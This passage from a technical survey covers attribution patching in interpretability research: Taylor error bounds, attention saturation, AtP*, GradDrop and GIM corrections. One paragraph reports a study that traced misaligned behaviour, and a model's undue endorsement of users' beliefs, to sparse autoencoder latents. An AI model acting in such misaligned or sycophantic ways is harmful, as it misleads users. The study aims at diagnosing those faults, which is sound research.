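Although R² is 0.26, the three edges with the highest estimates are exactly the right ones. The edges within the circuit can even be ranked in the wrong order without affecting the result. Errors in real models can be just as concentrated. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example.

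This explains how a bad approximation can do well, but not how it can beat a search that uses exact effects. The likely reason is that both methods are scored against a circuit drawn by humans, which Syed and colleagues admit is imperfect, rather than on Δ. ACDC also tests each edge after removing others, so an early mistake can affect later decisions. The benchmark doesn't show whether the selected edges reproduce the model's behaviour on their own, and it isn't evidence that gradients are more accurate than interventions. On the docstring task, using edge attribution patching to shrink the graph and then running ACDC on the remainder did better than edge attribution patching alone.

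### Sparse autoencoder latents

Heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated computations, which makes a circuit built from them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation x as a combination of many learned directions vᵢ, with only a few of them active at a time:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

The number fᵢ is the activation of latent i, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many latents as x has entries. Exact patching of so many latents would be very slow, but the chain rule gives each one's score from the gradient at x:

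Δ̂ᵢ = (∇ₓM · vᵢ)(fᵢ′ − fᵢ)

where fᵢ′ is the latent's value on the other prompt. Marks and colleagues keep ε as a component with its own score, so the model's output stays the same and the scores of the latents and ε add up to the score of x. In their autoencoders, ε accounts for 1–15% of the variance. One detail of the code matters here. If the program computes ε as x minus the reconstruction, any change in fᵢ changes ε by the opposite amount, and the latent's gradient comes out as zero. The program has to treat ε as a constant when it differentiates.

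For an edge from an upstream latent u to a downstream component d, the estimate is ∇_dM · J · δᵤ, where J is the Jacobian of d with respect to u. If d is an error vector, J has one row for each entry of d, but computing the product ∇_dM · J takes only one backward pass. For edges between the residual streams of successive layers, Marks and colleagues subtract the product of Jacobians along routes through the intervening attention and MLP components, leaving only the effect that those routes don't explain.

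They tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, including sentences where a clause separates the subject from its verb. Because the linear approximation was inaccurate in early layers, they computed the scores with integrated gradients, using ten points along the path. Fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. This comparison favors the latents, because each error term ε counts as one component although it is a whole vector, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model.

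A second experiment started from a classifier trained to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Approximate effect sizes were enough here, because they only had to narrow the latents to a list short enough for a person to read.

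### AND, OR and other interactions

The logical AND, M = xy, and the matching OR, M = x + y − xy, show what scores for single components can't capture. Their slopes depend on the base point, so the table covers both directions of patching:

| M and the change | Δ̂ for each input | Δ for each input | Sum of the two Δ̂ | Δ for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
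| AND, (1, 1) to (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| OR, (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR, (1, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The second and third columns agree in every row because both functions are linear in each input when the other is fixed. Exact activation patching would therefore miss the AND in the same way, and a better derivative wouldn't help.

When a single patch changes both inputs, however, exact patching captures the interaction and attribution patching doesn't. Suppose x and y both equal an upstream activation u, and we patch u from 0 to 1. The AND becomes M = u², whose slope at 0 is 0, so Δ̂ is 0 while Δ is 1. The OR becomes 2u − u², whose slope at 0 is 2, so Δ̂ is 2 while Δ is again 1. Patching a whole residual stream changes many features at once, which is another reason attribution patching does poorly there. The OR curve is steep at first and then flatter, like the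 outliers in the docstring model.

Careful choice of prompts can avoid some interactions. In the indirect object task, a head that copies the right name computes an AND, because it needs both a query about which name occurs twice and keys that mark where the names are. Nanda's two prompts have the same names in the same opening positions, so the keys are already in place and changing the query is enough. A researcher who already knows one input to an AND can also patch it first and take the gradient from that new state. With x set to 1, the slope of xy in y is 1, so the gradient shows the second input's effect.

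Running the exact patch on a component shows whether linearisation is the problem, because Δ and Δ̂ will differ if it is. Other limits remain even when the two agree. Anything the two prompts share has δ = 0 and so scores zero, including whatever makes the model predict a name next. Redundant components can each look unimportant, as in the last row of the table. The results also apply only to the kind of text the researcher chose. In the docstring model, one head copies repeated text in one part of the circuit and attends to the previous token in another, so narrower prompts could easily have shown only one of these behaviours.

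### Screening large models

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank all components by the size of Δ̂ and then measure the true effects exactly, starting from the top. They care much more about false negatives than false positives, because overestimating a component's effect only wastes one forward run, while a component whose effect is underestimated may never be measured. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this procedure found the largest effects with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components. It worked only somewhat less well when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. Their modified method, AtP*, addresses false negatives caused by saturated attention and by cancelling paths.

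The filter also works on more recent models. Zhang and colleagues tested it on individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B. They made a small number of exact measurements, on the neurons with the largest estimates, and found nearly all of the ten largest true effects.

Researchers now use linear estimates where exact patching would be impractical. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every neuron in a model to find those that support each of various tasks. It justifies the method by citing near state-of-the-art results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares ways of locating circuits. Those results are good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for the size of individual estimates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits on a large scale using a version of the linear estimate that averages gradients along a path.

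In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI searched about 2 million latents for the causes of bad behaviour. One of their models had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other ways. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses to the same prompts. For each latent, they estimated how the probability of each response would change if the activation's component along the latent's direction were set to its average value. They then selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in estimated change between misaligned and aligned responses.

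To check the selection, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered models by adding or suppressing each of these directions and had GPT-5 grade the results. Steering changed the behaviour for more of these latents than for the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The top latent, which they call "provocative", also ranked first in a second study, of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second. Steering shows that a latent can cause the behaviour, but Δ̂ estimates a different intervention, and a latent whose effect was badly underestimated would not have reached the top 100. They also warn that the estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between the latent's actual and average values.

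## When the Taylor error stays small

A first-order estimate is accurate when the gradient changes little between a and a + δ. Taylor's theorem gives a formula for the error in terms of this change.

### The quadratic term and the remainder

Let E = Δ − Δ̂ be the error of the estimate. Then

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ), where |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

H is the Hessian of M at the base point, and δᵀHδ is the rate at which the slope along the patch direction changes at the start of the step. ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, and Φ(δ) is what remains after the first- and second-order terms. L₃ bounds how quickly the Hessian changes on the straight line from a to a + δ.

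The bound requires a smoothness assumption, which Zhang and Wang make only for this line. M must have continuous second derivatives around the line. At a + tδ, a fraction t of the way along, the Hessian must also differ from H by at most L₃t‖δ‖, measured by the largest factor by which the difference can stretch a vector. The remainder adds up these differences along the line with weight 1 − t, because a change earlier in the step affects more of the remaining distance. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, which gives the bound.

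For the function ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ from the first section, a step of 1 in both inputs from (2, 5) leaves a remainder of 0.114 after the quadratic term. The smallest valid L₃ is 0.48 and ‖δ‖ is √2, so the bound is 0.227, about twice the actual remainder. With the same L₃, halving the step divides the quadratic term by four and the bound by eight.

The parts of a transformer mostly satisfy the assumption. The third derivative of GELU never exceeds 0.78 in absolute value, softmax is smooth everywhere, and normalisation is smooth unless its scale is close to zero. But these facts don't give a useful L₃ for a whole network, because the constants can multiply from layer to layer. Zhang and Wang therefore estimated L₃ by computing Hδ at the start, middle and end of the path, for every attention head on 20 prompts. The resulting bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. At the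 median, the bound was 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma.

The failures don't contradict the theorem, because three points on a line give only a minimum value for L₃, so the computed bound may be too small. Most of the failures in GPT-2 were in the first layer, where the estimated L₃ was more than 30 times its value in the middle layers. The bound also can't replace exact patching in practice, because estimating L₃ this way requires the patched run at the end of the path, which already gives Δ.

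### ReLU networks

A network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs violates the smoothness assumption. While every ReLU stays on or off, the network is linear and its Hessian is zero. When one of them switches, the slope jumps. Suppose the slope of M(a + tδ) in t starts at s₀ and jumps to s₁ at t₁, to s₂ at t₂, and so on. The error is then

E = Σ (s_k − s_{k−1})(1 − t_k)

Each switch adds an error equal to the change in slope, measured per full step, times the fraction of the step that remains. As x moves from 0 to 2 in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), this slope falls from 2 to 0 halfway through the step, so the error is −2 × ½ = −1, the same overestimate as before.

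The estimate is exact if no ReLU switches, or if the errors from the switches happen to cancel. The quadratic term is zero at almost every base point, so it can't be used to tell these cases from a bad estimate. Real language models with ReLUs also contain softmax and normalisation, so their Hessians aren't zero, but the second derivatives still don't account for the switches.

GELU is a smoothed version of the same kink, and a large step can cause a similar error. Suppose M is a GELU neuron's output and its input goes from −3 to 3. The true effect is 3, but the first-order estimate is −0.07. The quadratic term is −0.56, so adding it makes the estimate worse. The cubic bound holds, but it allows a remainder as large as 28.

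### What counts as a small change

Nanda suggests that linear estimates work best when a patch changes only a small fraction of the residual stream, when it comes near the end of the model, and when it doesn't move an important nonlinearity from a flat region to a steep one.

Relative size matters because of normalisation, and Zhang and Wang's median errors for different components fit this account:

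| Component | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 5.1% | 4.1% | – |
| Neurons, after the activation function | – | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 32.8% | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Residual stream | 42.1% | 45.4% | – |

Patching the whole stream gives about ten times the error of patching one head. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error is 45.6% for patching the output of a whole MLP layer and 5.4% for a head. The error also depends on the replacement value. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7% when the second prompt differed by one random token, 16% with activations from an unrelated prompt, and 18% with zeros.

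The depth of a patch affects the error because each later layer can change the slope again. In GPT-2, the median estimate of L₃ falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B shows no such trend, so this may not be general. Estimates for late patches can still be inaccurate. Nanda expected estimates for the residual stream near the final layer to be almost perfect, but found that the last normalisation spoiled them.

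Third, the error depends on where the step starts and ends. An attention weight that goes from 0.3 to 0.7 produces a smaller error than one that goes from almost 0 to almost 1. Starting in a flat region makes the estimate too small, which is the more harmful error when screening components. Starting in a steep region and ending in a flat one makes it too large.

### Curvature inside and after a component

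Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. For a neuron with input z and output y = f(z), the chain rule separates the two sources:

d²M/dz² = (dM/dy)·f″(z) + (d²M/dy²)·f′(z)²

The first term comes from the curvature of the activation function, scaled by the slope of the later network. The second comes from the curvature of the later network. Zhang and Wang compared the full second derivative on the left with f″(z) alone. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 across three model families, and their correlation was 0.04. Predicting the Taylor error with ½f″(z)δ² was off by more than 750%, far worse than making no correction.

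This shows that f″(z) is useless on its own, but it doesn't show that the later network causes most of the error. The first term also contains dM/dy, which differs from neuron to neuron, so f″(z) alone could correlate poorly with the full second derivative even if everything after the neuron were linear.

Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, but in Pythia-2.8B the median error is 35.4% before and 6.2% after. The activation function is the only difference, so it, rather than later steps, must cause most of the error in the first case. This supports Kramár and colleagues' choice to take the derivative after the activation function. For attention heads, all of the curvature does come from later steps, because a head's output is added to the residual stream.

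### Error rates by model and task

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists accurate and efficient attribution as an unsolved problem because gradients give only a first-order approximation, which is sometimes poor. It also reports that the fast approximations work well in practice. Zhang and Wang's results for whole tasks help explain how both can be true.

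Their main measure is the top-5 error. It is the mean absolute error for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. M is the log-probability of the correct token.

| Model | Indirect object | Greater than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
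| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

Factual recall has the largest error in every model that Zhang and Wang tested on it, and larger models do no better than small ones. The corrupted prompts may be part of the reason. The indirect object task swaps one name for another, while the other two tasks insert a random token, which can disturb much more of the sentence. But the type of corruption can't fully explain the difference, since the "greater than" task uses the same kind and has smaller errors. The lowest error, 7.4%, is the least reliable figure because the "greater than" task needs each two-digit number to be a single token, and Zhang and Wang note that Gemma's tokeniser splits them.

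These rates are well above the medians of 4% to 7% for attention heads. A typical head has little effect and a small error, while the top-5 error covers the components that researchers most want to get right. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily reduce it. On a single prompt, the errors of many components also share a sign.

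Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 belongs to the known circuit for the indirect object task, but its effect is badly underestimated. Its true effect of 0.765 is the seventh largest of the 144 heads, while its estimate of 0.174 is too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranks 27th. Zhang and Wang attribute such underestimates to heads with large activations, which tend to have a large δ. The other 19 heads in the true top 20 are also in the estimated top 20. Measuring the 30 heads with the highest estimates exactly would therefore find all 20, but taking the estimated top 20 as the circuit would miss an important head.

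Across all heads, Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and true effects ranges from 0.35 for the indirect object task in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. The estimates therefore put about 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the right order. For factual recall in Gemma, they rank the heads well despite a top-5 error of 52%.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a score for finding bad estimates without measuring Δ:

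R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

The score is the size of the quadratic term relative to the estimate. Computing it requires one Hessian-vector product, which can also be used to correct the estimate. For head 11 in layer 4, the quadratic term is 0.230 and the estimate is 0.174, so the score is 1.32. A score near 1 means the quadratic term could double the estimate or cancel it.

The remainder determines how far the score R̃ can be from the true relative error |E|/|Δ̂|. Let α = L₃‖δ‖³/(3|δᵀHδ|), the bound on the remainder divided by the size of the quadratic term. If α is below 1, the relative error lies between (1 − α)R̃ and (1 + α)R̃. For example, if the score is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the error is between 40% and 60% of the estimate.

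Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see whether it could detect relative errors above 50%. The AUC was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates (precision).

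These percentages imply about 580 bad estimates. The flag catches roughly 520 of them, misses 60 and raises 920 false alarms. Since each false alarm wastes little compute, this is a usable filter. Patching the 1,440 flagged components instead of all 3,600 would fix nine tenths of the bad estimates.

A second test gave much better results. Zhang and Wang sorted the components into quartiles, once by ‖δ‖ and once by the size of the true effect. Outside the lowest quartile, the AUC was above 0.97 in every model they evaluated.

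The lowest quartile probably explains most of the difference. When the true effect is almost zero, a negligible absolute error is a large relative error, and the score divides by an estimate close to zero. Such components can add many "bad" estimates to the pooled sample that the score is unlikely to identify. The pooled AUC also compares components from different quartiles, and a score can rank well within each quartile but badly between them. Precision also depends on how common bad estimates are. They make up only about a sixth of the pooled sample, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

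The pooled figures also imply that a yes-or-no flag at 0.3 would have an AUC of about 0.79. The full score can do worse only if the bad estimates among the flagged components tend to have lower scores than the good ones. An extremely high score is therefore not a stronger warning than a moderately high one, perhaps because it often reflects a tiny denominator. The threshold may also need adjusting for each use. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, 0.3 flagged 7% of components instead of 40%.

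The quartiles of ‖δ‖ are more useful to a researcher than those of the true effect, because ‖δ‖ is known before any patching. A low score still does not guarantee a small error. On factual recall, adding the quadratic term to the estimates lowers the top-5 error by only 3 to 9 percentage points, so most of the error there is in the remainder, which the score does not measure.

### Stable regions and their boundaries

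A large remainder means the slope changes along the path in ways the first two derivatives at the base point don't predict. Researchers can observe this by gradually moving an activation from one value to another. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) describes plateaus around real activations, where small changes have little effect on the output.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token. They interpolated linearly between the two prompts' residual streams at that token after the first layer, and measured how far the final stream moved. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost linearly. For dissimilar ones, it stayed nearly flat, jumped, and became flat again. The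 logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions changed in much the same way, so the jump would affect a typical M as well.

Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions with sharp boundaries. The regions develop during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps became steeper with more training. In the Qwen2 and OLMo families, the jumps also became steeper with model size, up to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

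These regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. On a path that crossed a single region boundary in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates in the last layer changed sign. Most of these sign changes must have little effect or cancel out, so counting them would predict the error poorly.

Suppose M crosses a boundary along the path, rising from 0 to 1 as the sigmoid M(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(t − ½))). The full step changes M by almost exactly 1, but the slope at t = 0 gives an estimate of 0.0009, and the quadratic term adds only 0.009. At the midpoint the slope is 5, so an estimate based there would be five times too large. The reliability score at t = 0 is about 10, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, but we can't determine the size of the effect from the second derivative. The median error for the residual stream is around 45%, not close to 100%, so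 real transitions are usually gentler.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, investigated what causes the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The boundary between plateaus became sharper with each layer between the change and the measurement, which supports Nanda's view that later patches are easier to approximate. Holding the MLP outputs at their average over the path removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention outputs made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus. The Jacobians of the MLPs were also much larger at the boundary than on either side, so a slope measured on one side poorly predicts the change across the boundary.

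This may explain why Syed and colleagues' worst estimates, which were for the docstring model, were too large instead of too small. That model has only attention layers, and without MLPs it may not have had plateaus around its activations.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early residual-stream activations in six models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, and found plateaus there too. Rotations in directions that represent a single concept, such as the average difference in activations between sentences with "he" and "she", left the plateau sooner than rotations in mixtures of two such directions.

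An exponent p summarises the difference. It is 2 if the response depends on a quadratic form in the change, as it would if the network were linear. The exponent was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random directions and principal components. The departure from 2 is consistent but small. If the network is equally sensitive to two directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture of them must be about 5% larger than either one alone to leave the plateau.

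The Taylor error also depends on the activation where the approximation starts. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder latents and found that the plateaus around them were less pronounced than those around real ones. Testing a linear estimate with random directions or artificial activations may therefore give misleading results about its accuracy for real patches.

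Attribution patching usually starts from a real activation, so its base point is likely to be on a plateau. A single head may change the residual stream too little to leave the plateau, so Δ and Δ̂ are both small and can agree well. Several heads together may still cross a boundary and change the prediction, like the two inputs of the AND in the previous section. Choosing prompts that differ in only one word doesn't rule out such a crossing, since one of the pairs with a sharp jump differed only in "her" versus "him".

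## Saturated attention and cancelling paths

The plateaus in the residual stream come mainly from the MLPs, and researchers can find the plateaus' boundaries only by experiment. Attention also has flat regions, but when a single attention score varies, a short formula gives their exact shape. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant are queries and keys whose attention scores start in one of these flat regions.

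### One moving score

Consider a head at one query position, with scores s₁ to s_T, and suppose that a patch to the key at position j changes only s_j. The weight on position j is then a sigmoid of that score:

A_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_j) + Σ_{k≠j} exp(s_k)) = σ(s_j − c)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and c, which stays fixed, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(s_k) over the other positions. The relative score z = s_j − c equals the log-odds of the weight, log(A_j/(1 − A_j)).

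If z rises from −6 to +2, the weight rises from 0.0025 to 0.88. The slope of the sigmoid, A_j(1 − A_j), is about 0.0025 at z = −6, so the linear estimate of the rise over 8 units is only 0.02. The true rise is 44 times larger. Adding the quadratic term increases the estimate to only 0.10. The same error occurs at the other end of the curve, where a fall from +6 to −2 takes the weight from almost 1 to 0.12, but the linear estimate of the change is again 0.02.

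The formula also shows how far a score must move before a small weight α becomes large. If the score changes by u, the new weight is σ(log(α/(1 − α)) + u), which reaches one half at u = log((1 − α)/α), or about log(1/α) for small α. The weight rises from about 0.12 two units below this threshold to about 0.88 two units above it.

| Weight α at the base point | Score change that brings it to ½ | Linear estimate of the rise | True rise |
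|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.0009 | 0.50 |

Making α ten times smaller adds only about 2.3 to the required score change but cuts the slope about tenfold, so the estimate gets worse quickly. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study patches along a single learned direction, which often change the output more than copying the whole activation does. Inside the network, most of this excess passes through attention, because a single-direction patch can raise attention to a position where copying the whole activation leaves it unchanged.

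The linear estimate makes the opposite error, overestimating the change, when the curve is steep at the base point and flat at the endpoint. At z = 0 the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. If z rises to 8, the linear estimate is a rise of 2, which would give an impossible weight of 2.5. The true rise is about 0.5.

The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on which run is the base. Reversing the first example, so that the key goes from +2 down to −6, gives an estimate of −0.84 against a true change of −0.88, whereas patching in the original direction gave a nearly useless estimate.

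### Recomputing the softmax exactly

To see what this does to M, let g_j be the derivative of M with respect to the weight A_j, as if each weight could change independently. Let ḡ be the average of these derivatives over all positions, weighted by A. The chain rule then gives

∂M/∂s_j = A_j (g_j − ḡ)

Raising s_j takes weight from the other positions, so the slope is A_j times the difference between position j's contribution and the average. If A_j is almost 0, the slope is small. If A_j is almost 1, the slope is also small, because position j dominates the average and the difference is small.

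AtP*, the 2024 method of Kramár and colleagues, avoids linearising this softmax. For the query at position i, with corrupted activations going into a clean run, the procedure is:

1. Take the dot products of the corrupted query with all the clean keys.
2. Apply the softmax to get the patched weights A′_ij.
3. Multiply each change in weight by the gradient at that weight on the clean run, and add up the products: Δ̂ = Σ_j (A′_ij − A_ij) g_ij.

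A key at position j affects one score at every query position from j onwards, so its estimate adds up the changes over all of them:

Δ̂ = Σ_{i≥j} Σ_k (A′_ik − A_ik) g_ik

Suppose the position in the first example has g = 3 and the others have g = 0. Ordinary attribution patching gives 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, and the recomputed softmax gives 0.88 × 3 = 2.6.

Patching a query or key doesn't change the values, so the head's output is linear in its attention weights. The corrected method therefore computes the exact change in the head's output and linearises only what comes after it. The remaining error is the same as in a linear estimate of patching that output directly, and it is usually small for a single head. But the softmaxes of later heads are still linearised, so the corrected estimate can be far too small if the patch's main effect is to switch attention in a later layer.

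The query correction takes about as much compute as the model's ordinary attention step. The key correction looks more expensive, because each of T keys affects up to T query positions with up to T weights each, so the obvious calculation grows with T³. The sigmoid form removes one factor of T. One matrix product of corrupted keys with clean queries gives every score change, the log-odds formula turns each into a new weight on the patched key, and the other weights keep their proportions. For one query position, the key's contribution is then

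(A′_j − A_j)/(1 − A_j) · (g_j − ḡ)

Both corrections together take less compute than two forward passes of the model.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, paired with one about Beijing. They patched every query, key, value and head output at every position and compared the true and estimated rankings of their effects. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. In many of these cases the patch greatly changed some attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the errors. Recomputing the softmax removed most of the errors.

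The correction also helped when they averaged over 120 prompt pairs from the indirect object task. But AtP* did notably worse on that task when they reversed the patch, putting clean activations into the corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation. As in the sigmoid example, reversing a patch can make an estimate less accurate, but AtP* already recomputes the patched head's softmax, so the cause would have to be further downstream.

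### Paths that cancel

An estimate can also be near zero because a component affects M along paths with opposite signs. Suppose a neuron raises M by 10 directly, through the residual stream to the unembedding, and lowers it by 9 through a head in layer 4, so the true effect Δ is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

GradDrop, the other correction in AtP*, breaks up such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding that output at its clean value. If Δ̂_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ dropped, the component's score is

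(1/(L − 1)) Σ_ℓ |Δ̂_ℓ|

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer gives an estimate of zero.

If the neuron above is in layer 2 of a six-layer model, dropping layer 4 leaves only the direct path and gives an estimate of 10. Dropping layer 2 gives 0, and dropping any one of the other four layers leaves the estimate at 0.1. The score is 10.4/5 ≈ 2.1, which is large enough to attract attention.

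The score is always positive and no longer estimates Δ. If the two effects cancelled exactly, Δ would be 0, but GradDrop would still give the neuron a score of about 2, and the researcher would waste one forward run checking it. The benefit also shrinks in deeper models, because the one informative estimate is averaged with more uninformative ones. In a model with 36 layers, the same neuron would score only 0.38.

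To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above. For the three worst errors that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect paths.

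The L backward passes take a lot of compute, although reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes. Exact cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many pairs removes much of the problem without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* only for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also leave out GradDrop when scoring edges, because scoring each edge separately already exposes paths with opposite signs.

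### A statistical check for missed components

Neither correction guarantees that the ranking contains every important component. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a check that doesn't use gradients. They set aside the components with the highest AtP* scores, 1,024 of them in their experiments, and test the rest by patching random subsets:

1. Include each component in the subset with a small probability p, such as 1%.
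2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in M.
3. Repeat this many times. For each component, subtract the average change over the subsets without it from the average over the subsets with it.

If effects add up, the difference is an unbiased estimate of the component's own effect. If components interact in pairs, the bias is p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. A smaller p reduces this bias but requires more samples.

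A t-test then turns the differences into an upper bound. Its null hypothesis is that a component has an effect of at least θ, instead of the usual hypothesis of no effect, because researchers want to exclude an effect that large. The test statistic t is θ minus the size of the measured difference, all divided by the standard error. For example, if the difference is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.01, a threshold of θ = 0.05 gives t = 3 and, with many samples, a p-value of about 0.001. The largest p-value among the remaining components is the p-value for the hypothesis that at least one of them reaches θ. The upper bound is the smallest θ for which the test still rejects this hypothesis.

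In one experiment, a fairly large effect was missing from the top 1,024, and the bound settled near that effect's true size after relatively few samples. In another, no large effect was missing, and the bound kept falling as samples accumulated. The check is most efficient for large sets of prompts, because each random subset can use a different prompt pair.

The bound applies only to components patched one at a time, so two components that can replace each other could both pass the test as negligible.

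### Keys that back each other up

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe how the softmax creates this kind of redundancy. Suppose a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we make either of the first two scores very low, that position's weight moves to the other one and the output is still 1. Only lowering both scores moves the weight to the third position and reduces the output to 0, so this is another OR. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair.

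The slope formula gives the same result. The derivatives g₁ and g₂ both equal the average ḡ, so the slope is 0 for both scores. Exact patching of one key would also give 0, so the zero isn't an approximation error, and recomputing the softmax doesn't change it.

An approximation error appears when a patch changes both scores together. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Lowering one of the two large scores by 8 reduces the output only from 0.99 to 0.98. Lowering both by 8 reduces it to 0.03, a fall of 0.96, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.08. The two positions act like a single saturated position with a weight of 0.99. If an earlier component feeds both keys, patching it changes both scores, and attribution patching can underestimate its effect by a factor of 12.

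Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They took the attention patterns that contained the most important 1% of weights and counted those where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they plotted, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

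Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward run unchanged and alters the backward pass in three places:

- At each softmax, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and computes the gradient from the resulting flatter weights. In the example, the weight on the third position rises from 0.01 to 0.066, so g₁ − ḡ rises by the same amount and the gradient no longer almost vanishes.
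- At each normalisation, it treats the scale as a constant.
- At each product of two activations (query with key, attention weight with value, and the gates in some MLPs), it halves the gradient.

Halving the gradient corrects the double counting seen earlier with x₁x₂. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query 4X and a key 5X, whose product is 180 at X = 3. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, so halving it gives the right answer. For small changes, though, the ordinary gradient is nearly right and halving it makes it wrong. If X falls from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the gradient predicts 12 and the halved gradient predicts 6.

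A single head usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so halving should make many estimates for heads worse. The halving also compounds, so the estimate for a path through three attention layers shrinks by at least a factor of eight. Edin and colleagues themselves call the correction an oversimplification, since one component may affect the query much more than the key.

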